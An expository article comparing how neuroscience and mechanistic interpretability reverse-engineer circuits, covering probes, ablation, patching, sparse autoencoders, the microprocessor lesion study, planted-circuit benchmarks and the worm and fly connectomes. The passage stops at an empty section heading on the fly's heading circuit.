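# What neuroscience's attempts to reverse-engineer circuits teach about interpreting neural networks

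## How neuroscience and interpretability study circuits

A circuit is a set of connected units that together produce a particular behaviour or computation. In an animal the units are neurons, and neuroscientists have spent decades looking for the circuits that let a fly see motion or a lobster grind its food. Artificial neural networks, the software behind current image classifiers and chatbots, also consist of connected units. Nobody designs what each unit does. A training procedure adjusts the connection strengths until the network performs well, so its developers do not know how it works inside. Interpretability is the study of how such a network computes its outputs from its internal parts. Researchers often call it mechanistic interpretability, to distinguish it from work that relates outputs to inputs without looking inside. Barrett, Morcos and Macke, in *Analyzing biological and artificial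 neural networks*, write that both fields face the challenge of analysing the representations inside a network that solves complex tasks.

### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals to others. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along a thin fibre to the neuron's contacts with other cells, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a chemical that changes the receiving cell's voltage. This change can excite the cell, bringing it closer to its threshold, or inhibit it, making it less likely to fire. A neuron's spikes are all much the same size, so physiologists usually describe its output by its firing rate, the number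 of spikes per second. Some neurons, including many in worms and in the fly's visual system, signal through graded changes in voltage instead of spikes.

An artificial unit is far simpler. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. For three inputs the unit's output, its activation, is

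y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 1.0 and −0.8 and the bias is −0.2. With inputs of 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.2, so the activation is 1.0. If the third input rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.6 and the nonlinearity sets the activation to zero. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) interpret a positive weight as the earlier unit exciting the later one, and a negative weight as the earlier unit inhibiting it. The nonlinearity matters because without it, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

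A unit's activation corresponds roughly to a neuron's firing rate. This simplification leaves out the timing of spikes, the variety of cell types and the chemical signals that alter how neurons respond. A neuron in the mammalian cortex also generally excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, while an artificial unit can have a positive weight to one target and a negative weight to another. The science historian Matthew Cobb went further in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), saying that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all." Many brain circuits are also recurrent, meaning that signals loop back to the neurons they came from, whereas the transformer, the design behind most language models, passes activations forward through a series of layers. This difference affects which methods carry over, because some of the strongest tools in neuroscience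 exist to analyse recurrent systems, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*.

### Reverse-engineering a circuit

Reverse-engineering a circuit means stating which parts do what, how they interact, and what would happen if someone changed them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps that apply to engines as well as networks. The investigator breaks the system into simpler parts, proposes what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests the proposal. A failed test can mean that the proposed roles were wrong or that the system should have been divided differently. For Sharkey and colleagues, someone understands a network's decision-making when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal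 such as controlling it.

The three-input unit can be described precisely enough to test. "The third input inhibits the unit" is true but imprecise. When the first two inputs are 2 and 1, the weights imply that the third input silences the unit once it reaches 2.25, and that halving its weight would raise this threshold to 4.5. Olah and colleagues apply the same standard to real circuits, holding that anyone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

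A correct description of a circuit at one level can also leave another level unexplained. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Two circuits can use the same algorithm but have different parts, or solve the same problem with different algorithms. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adopts neuroscience's view that a complex network needs to be studied at several levels together, from behaviour through wiring and population activity to single neurons.

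### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about circuits comes in five main kinds, each with a counterpart in artificial networks.

| Evidence | Question | In neuroscience | In artificial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | Does the method find a mechanism that someone already knows? | Analysis of a human-made device, such as a microprocessor | Analysis of a network with a known algorithm |
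| Wiring | Which units can influence which? | Connectome | Weights |
| Interventions | Does the behaviour depend on this part? | Lesions, silencing, stimulation | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
| Recordings | What does activity vary with? | Tuning, decoding, population activity | Activations, probes |
| Trained models | What solution does learning this task tend to produce? | Comparison of a trained network with recorded neurons | Comparison of separately trained networks |

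Known-answer tests evaluate the methods themselves. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, observes that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common analysis tools quickly identify the phenomena they study. She proposes testing these tools on artificial networks, because they roughly resemble biological networks and researchers can inspect them completely.

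A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. The nearest equivalent in an artificial network is its weights, which give the sign and exact strength of every connection. In a connectome, the synapse count is only a rough guide to strength, and the sign has to be inferred from other evidence, such as the chemical that the neuron releases.

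Recordings show how activity relates to something outside the circuit. To measure a neuron's tuning, an experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, and plots the response. The same procedure works on an artificial unit. When the information is spread across many cells, researchers train a simple classifier to predict the property from the whole pattern of activity. Neuroscientists call this decoding, and interpretability researchers call the classifier a probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading patterns in brain scans. Representational similarity analysis, which also comes from brain imaging, measures how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are. Researchers can then compare a brain's table of differences with a network's, even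 when no neuron corresponds to any particular unit.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that later stages of the computation use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. For example, a layer may carry a trace of a sentence's grammar that no later layer uses. To test whether the information is used, a researcher has to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes too.

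Neuroscientists can lesion tissue, which removes it permanently, silence it temporarily, or stimulate it. Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons responsive to light, can both silence and stimulate. In an artificial network, the equivalent of removing tissue is ablation. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), for example, defines its neuroscience-inspired ablation as setting weights in a trained network to zero, which blocks the flow of signals through them.

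The example unit, which was silent with inputs of 2, 1 and 3, shows how ablation, activation patching and steering differ. Ablating the third input means setting it to zero, which raises the activation to 1.8. Activation patching replaces the third input with its value from the earlier run, 1, and the activation returns to 1.0. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the third input accounts for the entire change. Steering adds a chosen amount to the activations along some direction. Adding 2 to the first input, for example, raises the output to 0.4 even though the third input still inhibits the unit. The closest biological equivalent of steering is stimulation. Patching in a brain would require an experimenter to recreate activity from one moment at another, neuron by neuron, and Mineault and colleagues report that even patterned optogenetics, the nearest technique, has had limited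 adoption.

Even a clean intervention can fail to show what a part computes. In the run with inputs of 2, 1 and 1, removing either the first or the second input silences the unit, although the second weight is twice the first. Ablation alone would make the two inputs look interchangeable. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, meaning that the behaviour depends on a part, from causal role, meaning what the part computes. They advise stating the operation that a part supposedly performs and deriving predictions that a rival account would not share, including which quantities should stay the same.

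Neuroscientists use trained artificial networks to generate hypotheses. They train a network on a task that an animal performs and compare the network's units with recorded neurons. A match suggests that the task favours a certain solution, though different mechanisms can produce similar activity. Interpretability researchers train several networks separately to test a related hypothesis, that the same features and circuits form in each. Olah and colleagues named this hypothesis universality.

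### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

All of these methods require choosing what counts as a part. Early interpretability researchers mostly chose the single unit, in keeping with neuroscience's neuron doctrine, the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. But a unit is hard to interpret when it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such units polysemantic. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations and can't be interpreted as any one of them. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity.

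A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and it doesn't need its own unit. The activations a and b of two units define a point on a plane, and a feature may correspond to a direction on that plane. A later unit could compute the feature's value as 0.6a + 0.8b, while another computes a different weighted sum. A network can use more of these directions than it has units, which is called superposition.

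A network can represent more features than it has units by assigning them directions that are almost perpendicular. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading one feature picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Olah and colleagues describe a network that spreads its car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same image, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network has more units free for other features.

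A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as a sum of items from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + c

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is a non-negative number for how strongly that direction is present for this input, and c is a constant. The dictionary usually has many more items than the layer has units. In the classic version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f values. The penalty drives most f values to zero, so only a few items are active for any one input. Researchers inspect the inputs that activate an item to guess what it stands for, and can then check the guess by steering the network along that item's direction. Mineault and colleagues pair the method with sparse coding in neuroscience, which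 also describes activity by a few active elements at a time. Hu and colleagues caution that the decomposition is not unique, so an item in the dictionary is still a hypothesis about what the network uses.

Single neurons may still be informative in the brain. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) base their argument on two biological limits: firing rates cannot be negative, and energy and space are limited. In a model without such limits, one could often rotate the representation, mixing the units together, and lose nothing. The biological limits make some arrangements more efficient than others. Whittington and Dorrell argue that this produces single-neuron responses characteristic of particular algorithms, which would let researchers infer the algorithm from the responses.

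### Where the comparison came from

Interpretability researchers drew the parallel with neuroscience themselves. *Zoom In*, published in March 2020 by six researchers then at OpenAI, proposed an approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology" and asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. It made three claims, which it labelled speculative: features are the basic unit of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

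They openly borrowed methods from visual neuroscience to argue that some units detect curves. They collected the natural images that activated a unit most, presented synthetic curves, and rotated images to see whether the response passed to a neighbouring unit. They also argued from the weights, reading the detection algorithm from the connections into each unit, checking which later units used its output, and setting the weights of a replacement circuit by hand. The acknowledgements thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing the group in 2019 about tuning curves and families of neurons.

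The Transmitter's *Trading places* later called the programme "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems" and reported that neuroscientists responded enthusiastically, bringing their analyses of tuning, population activity and ablation. The article also expressed doubt that these methods will be enough, because complex systems are hard to understand with them in either field. Olah drew the opposite lesson from the comparison in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists the advantages of studying a system in which every neuron can be measured.

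By 2026, Olah was directly asking neuroscientists for help. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (ccli, 2026) gives one attendee's account of his keynote at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so failing to understand them would be a bad sign for understanding brains. ccli accepted the argument but thought Olah had misjudged his audience, most of whom had stayed in neuroscience to understand animals. Audience members applauded an openly hostile question.

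## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor

One way to test whether a method can explain an unfamiliar circuit is to try it on a device people already understand. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, got this idea from his high school mathematics teacher, who recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, and he suspected that something was wrong with how biologists approached such problems. So he imagined them trying to repair his wife's broken transistor radio, knowing only that it was a box that should play music. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway.

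Lazebnik's imaginary biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Removing a certain wire stops the music, because it is the only link to a long extendable metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. Another laboratory then discovers a graphite object that some radios need instead, and later a switch that determines which of the two a radio uses. The biologists end up knowing every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can then replace a part that has visibly burnt, but they can't repair a radio whose adjustable parts have drifted out of tune, because neither the look of a part nor its connections reveal its setting. Lazebnik blamed the biologists' language. Biologists draw arrows between molecules without quantities, while an engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each component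 and follows fixed rules, so any engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, picks out the few that fail to display video, and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still can't explain how the computer works.

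### A chip with known workings

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the thought experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, the Atari video game console. A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. Their map contains 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. A simulation built from the map can run the original games while recording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

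Jonas explained in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* why the two wanted such a system. Neuroscientists could not test their analysis algorithms without the large datasets they hoped to collect, and without tested algorithms, they could not know whether those datasets would be useful. With the chip, they could have unlimited data and check every conclusion.

Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each. They treated the three games as the chip's behaviours, and the recordings as if they came from an animal's brain.

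Jonas and Kording also stated in advance what a satisfying explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in registers, which store one byte each, the signals cause the arithmetic unit to add them and store the result. The unit's adder consists of one-bit adders, each of which takes two binary digits and produces their sum and a carry. A one-bit adder consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each gate consists of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would reveal it.

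### Wiring and lesions

The wiring map is a perfect connectome. Jonas and Kording took the part of the chip that contains three of its registers and applied an algorithm that groups transistors by their connections and the distances between them. Some of the groups made sense. One contained transistors that hold a state from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse, and another controlled the exchange of data between the registers and a shared line. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, but a neuroscientist might take such groups for different cell types. The grouping also didn't reveal the cycle in which the chip fetches and decodes instructions. The same map had been enough to simulate the whole chip, so a simulation can reproduce every behaviour of a system without explaining how it works.

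For the lesions, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording joked that the 186 transistors that mattered for only one game might include a "Donkey Kong transistor". They immediately called the finding "grossly misleading", since transistors implement simple functions such as addition and have no connection with any particular game.

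The apparent specialisation comes from the choice of behaviours. A game is a list of instructions, and different games use different instructions before the first frame appears. Suppose only Donkey Kong performs a certain kind of subtraction while it starts up. A transistor needed for that subtraction will then look like a Donkey Kong transistor. If the experimenters add a fourth game that performs the same subtraction, the transistor becomes a "two-game" transistor, although the chip hasn't changed. If they replace Donkey Kong with a game that never subtracts, the transistor seems to do nothing. The lesion shows that the game needs the transistor under these conditions, but it can't show what the transistor does, because each game mixes many operations and no comparison between the games isolates one of them.

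The type of lesion also matters. A transistor stuck on differs from a missing one because it conducts all the time, even when it should block the current. Forcing transistors off could well have produced different counts.

### Recordings of activity

The remaining analyses used only recorded activity. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a single smooth peak like those physiologists often find in neurons. The published examples include five such transistors, none directly related to the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording thought the tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. If the screen is darker during one stage and the chip is running different code, a transistor involved in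 that code will appear tuned to dark pixels.

They then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were barely correlated, but the transistors did not act independently as a group. When they shuffled the recordings to estimate how often independent transistors would switch on at the same time, the estimate was badly wrong. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong collective patterns in real neurons, and have often hoped it would show how neurons interact. But transistors produce it through very simple interactions, so the combination reveals little about the interactions behind it.

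Neuroscientists also record local field potentials, electrical signals that average the activity of many cells near an electrode. The equivalent for the chip was the total switching within a small region, smoothed over time. These averages looked like brain signals. Each region had its own rhythms, and power fell with frequency in roughly the way some researchers consider a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself on the boundary between order and disorder. But the chip's specific frequencies are by-products of the computation and are of little help in understanding how information flows.

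Granger causality gave more accurate results. This method tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal's future, beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. Jonas and Kording applied it to the averaged signals from five regions of known function. It correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits, which hold information about recent results, and that the registers affect the accumulator, a special register used in arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Nobody could have told the correct connections from the false ones without a diagram of the chip.

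The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates a large recording as a sum of a few non-negative patterns that grow or shrink over time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but Jonas and Kording used only six patterns, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

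All three signals are real and important, so the analysis recovered something true. Jonas and Kording still thought it gave little insight into how the chip processes information, because knowing that a clock exists does not explain what happens at each tick. Their comparison also depended on a list of known signals, without which a researcher would have had no names for the six patterns.

### Objections and replies

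The study concluded that current methods may fall short "regardless of the amount of data", but several scientists disputed how much of this applies to brains. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that the two cases were "not really comparable". He argued that one group's failure to understand a chip does not mean that a whole field will fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. He agreed, however, that more data alone would not solve the problem. He compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when astronomers had catalogued the planets' motions without understanding their cause.

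Jonas and Kording accepted that brains differ from processors. Neurons are noisy, vary far more than transistors and connect to many more partners, and evolution does not work like a small team of engineers. But they argued that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is deterministic, it has only a few thousand parts of one type, and experimenters can read and change any of them.

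A simpler system is not necessarily easier to analyze with these methods, though. In the blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist vigji points out that engineers deliberately separate a computer's layers. Transistor designers did not need to think about video games, and programmers could ignore the transistors as long as the instructions behaved as promised. This separation makes it unsurprising that correlating transistors with the screen reveals so little. In a brain, development and learning gradually adjust the parts according to how the whole system performs, which may tie the activity of single cells more closely to the outside world. vigji cites neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston and experiments that erased particular memories in animals. Training also adjusts an artificial network gradually, and vigji suggests that this is why interpretability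 researchers find so many more meaningful units than anyone found on the chip.

vigji presents this explanation as a guess, but it does weaken the inference from the chip to the brain. A method that fails on the chip may do better on a system shaped by learning. It does not rescue the individual findings that the chip reproduced. If a device with no Donkey Kong parts yields Donkey Kong lesions, and a transistor unrelated to brightness yields a brightness tuning curve, then a lesion effect or a tuning curve cannot establish a part's role by itself in any system.

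Other objections concern the experiments. The simulation was too slow to play a game for long, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware, so the chip only started each game and ran without a player. Many of its operations may never have occurred in the recordings. Jonas and Kording acknowledged this limitation and agreed that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. They did not write such a program because neuroscientists cannot make an animal's brain perform one isolated computation. This reason is fair if the aim is to imitate neuroscience as practised, but it means that the study did not test the best possible experiment on the chip.

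In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster described what a better experiment might be. An experimenter could set the voltages at a single transistor to learn how it switches, then do the same with small groups of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then impose inputs on a larger module and read its outputs. If pairs of binary numbers always produced their sum, the experimenter would know that the module was an adder. Combined with the wiring map, these results could build up the hierarchy that an engineer would accept. Jonas and Kording did not stimulate the processor this way. They said that knowing about adders would have let them search for one, but they doubted that neuroscientists could guess the right structure for a brain, because the set of possible models is enormous. Benster conceded that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has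 such a hierarchy.

Engineers do recover the workings of unfamiliar chips. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, describes how they start from the wiring, divide the gates into groups, identify the function of each group, recover the algorithm and then make sense of the whole design. They know from the start that chips contain registers and arithmetic circuits, and that designers separate the parts that carry data from the parts that control them. For encryption chips, one technique uses a form of lesion. Engineers introduce faults into the chip's memory elements, and they assume that faults in the control logic have different effects from faults in the data registers. They can learn from the damage because they have predicted what each kind of part would do when it fails. Jonas and Kording had no such prediction for their lesions, which agrees with Lazebnik's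 view of why a repairman succeeds where biologists do not.

Other researchers adopted the practice of testing methods on known systems. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends it for tinnitus research, including tests on trivial systems. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats the radio and the chip as evidence that neuroscience needs a formal definition of its goal.

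### A second attempt on the same chip

Kording returned to the chip in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022), this time trying only to work out from recordings which transistors influence which others. To get the correct answers, Wang and Kording changed the state of one transistor at a time and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. The wiring map could not supply these answers because it does not give the direction of influence, a point also made in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), which lists the chip among the datasets for testing such methods.

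These perturbations also revealed a problem with the original lesions. The effect of changing a transistor depends on what the chip is doing at the time. One transistor influenced a large part of the chip at one moment but almost nothing at two earlier moments. Another was wired to its neighbours but had no effect on any other transistor when Wang and Kording changed it.

Wang and Kording then trained an artificial network on recordings from half of the transistors and the correct answers for them, and tested it on the other half. They scored it by average precision, which is higher when a method ranks real influences above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of pairs that have a real influence, which was below 1% in the first stretch of recording.

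| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The network was trained only on Donkey Kong, so its scores on the other two games show that it had learned something about the chip itself. Plain correlation looks like a good method on a more common measure, the area under the ROC curve, where it reaches 0.87 for Donkey Kong. But when real influences are rare, a method can score high on that measure by correctly ranking the huge number of pairs with no influence low.

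The improvement is large, but the network needed thousands of perturbations with known results before it could interpret recordings. A neuroscientist would have to collect the equivalent data from a brain. Wang and Kording improved one step of the analysis but did not discover the processor's hierarchy, because even a complete list of influences between transistors would not identify registers or adders.

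### Planted circuits in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers can build their own known-answer tests by planting a circuit in a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, one component marks each position with 1 if it holds an x and 0 otherwise. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, then averages these marks. Because the compiler assigns each step to a known component, researchers can check whether a method finds the right components and correctly identifies their roles.

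Unlike ordinary trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights, and each variable has its own directions in activation space, with no superposition unless someone adds it afterwards. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic with *InterpBench*, a collection of trained transformers with known circuits. Their training procedure repeatedly patches activations and adjusts the weights until the output changes exactly as it would in a reference program. It also patches activations outside the intended circuit and penalises any effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, while the circuit stays where the researchers put it.

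When researchers plant a circuit in a network, they can score a method by the connections it finds and misses, much as Wang and Kording did with the transistors. Most networks of practical interest have no known circuit to compare against. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, therefore relies largely on interventions, such as measuring how well a proposed circuit preserves the full model's behaviour. In a second set of tests, methods had to locate a variable that the model uses in its computation. A supervised method, for which researchers specify the variable in advance, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary units.

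Planted circuits may not resemble learned ones. Even in *InterpBench*, training assigns each step to a chosen component and keeps the rest of the network from affecting the output. A network that learns a task without these constraints may spread a step over many components or use an algorithm that no programmer would write. A method that fails on a planted circuit has failed an easy test, but a high score may only mean that the method is good at finding neatly organized circuits.

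Lindsay raised this concern about known-answer tests in general. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with a discovery that their own knowledge guided them to, and simple test cases favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. She prefers ordinary trained networks to microprocessors and synthetic data because nobody knows the networks' algorithms. Researchers would have reason to trust a method if it produced a hypothesis about such a network that further experiments confirmed, ideally one about a mechanism nobody had thought of.

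## What complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly explain

The microprocessor's wiring map held enough information to run the chip's games in simulation. A connectome is less complete because it shows where neurons make contact but omits much of what determines whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, and how strongly.

### How researchers make a connectome

To map a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume and segments it, assigning each point to a cell. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one segmentation method, the flood-filling network, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the others in the same object. Other programs detect the synapses and predict which chemical each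 neuron releases. People then proofread the result, because the software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two.

In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) imaged the central nervous system of a male fruit fly with seven microscopes over 13 months, and they estimate that proofreading took 44 person-years. Of the synapses their detector reported, 18% were false, and it missed 19% of the real ones. These errors hardly matter for a connection with 50 synapses, but they can add a false connection of one or two synapses or hide a real one.

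The finished map gives each neuron's shape and position and the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. It doesn't give the strength of a synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect, or how easily each cell fires. The worm's map includes gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between two cells, but the automatic detectors used for the fly look for chemical synapses instead. Some signals also diffuse through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that have no contact with the sender. Whether a connection excites or inhibits can be uncertain too, since some neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals. Neuromodulation can also change the effect of a connection without changing the anatomy.

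### The worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge set out to map them in the early 1970s. The biologist Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student there, recalls in *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* (International Business Times Australia) that the group had bought a giant computer for the job. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers. They published the map in 1986.

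Biologists have since used the map to explain how particular sensations lead to particular movements, but it did not explain the worm's behaviour as a whole. One reason is that the same wiring is compatible with many different circuits. If ten connections could each be excitatory or inhibitory, there are 1,024 possible combinations of signs, even ignoring the connections' strengths. Gene expression now helps researchers estimate the signs, but the strengths remain unknown.

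Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the missing influences directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active, with coloured markers to identify each neuron. In 113 immobilised worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

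Of these pairs, 1,310 (6%) met a strict criterion for a functional connection, meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Many of the other pairs could not be classified, because they also failed the separate test that Randi and colleagues used to establish that a pair was functionally non-connected. A functional connection can be indirect, since a signal can travel through other neurons. The shortest anatomical path between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

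Anatomy predicted some of the results. Directly wired neurons were more likely to influence each other than neurons further apart in the network, but many directly wired pairs had no functional connection. To make a fair comparison, Randi and colleagues built a simulation that included every path through the network, with the strength of each connection based on synapse counts and its sign based on gene expression. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones.

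The overall agreement, measured by R², was below zero. A perfect prediction would score 1, and a negative score means the simulation did worse than assigning every pair the average response. Randi and colleagues then fitted the signs and strengths to the measurements, without adding connections to the map. The agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong signs and strengths were only part of the problem.

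Diffusing signals may also explain part of the mismatch between the measurements and the anatomy. In mutants with a defect in the release of many such signals, the two agreed somewhat better, though still poorly. In normal worms, some signals that depend on this kind of release acted in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct wired connection. The anatomy can also be misleading about whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases a peptide.

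A better simulation of the same wiring might agree more closely with the measurements, because this one relied on common assumptions about timing and dynamics that may be wrong. The worms could not move, and they were less active than ordinary worms even when free. Responses also varied from trial to trial, sometimes in sign. Still, the measured atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did. Modellers have started using it as a comparison. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* repeats the one-at-a-time stimulation in a simulation of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* acknowledges that its simulations lack the diffusing signals that the atlas captures.

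### The fly

The fruit fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented FlyWire, the map of a whole female brain. Laboratories at Harvard and Princeton later published a map of a female's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*, that map showed that many behaviours are controlled by local circuits near the body parts involved. A few months later, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented a map of a male's brain and nerve cord.

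| | FlyWire (female brain) | Male brain and nerve cord |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,255 | 166,700 |
| Synapses detected | about 130 million | 312 million |
| Synapses between proofread neurons | 54.5 million | about 125 million |

The neuron count for the male comes from the published abstract; the preprint gave 166,691. News reports give the male map either 125 million or more than 300 million connections. The larger figure includes every receiving site that the software detected. The smaller figure includes only the 40.1% of connections for which Berg and colleagues could assign both ends to a proofread neuron. Most of the loss is on the receiving side, where 42% of the sites belong to a proofread neuron, compared with 94% on the sending side. So even a "complete" connectome contains nearly all the neurons but fewer than half of the detected connections between them.

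A map of one fly is useful only if other flies have similar wiring. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that FlyWire largely agrees with an earlier map of part of another female's brain, both in the number of cells of each type and in the strong connections. Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, matched neurons between animals using only the pattern of connections. Their method used two male nerve cords as references to assign types to about 13,000 neurons in a female. Biologists call wiring that repeats across animals stereotyped. The main exception in the fly is the mushroom body, a structure needed for learning about smells, where some connections look almost random.

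### The heading circuit

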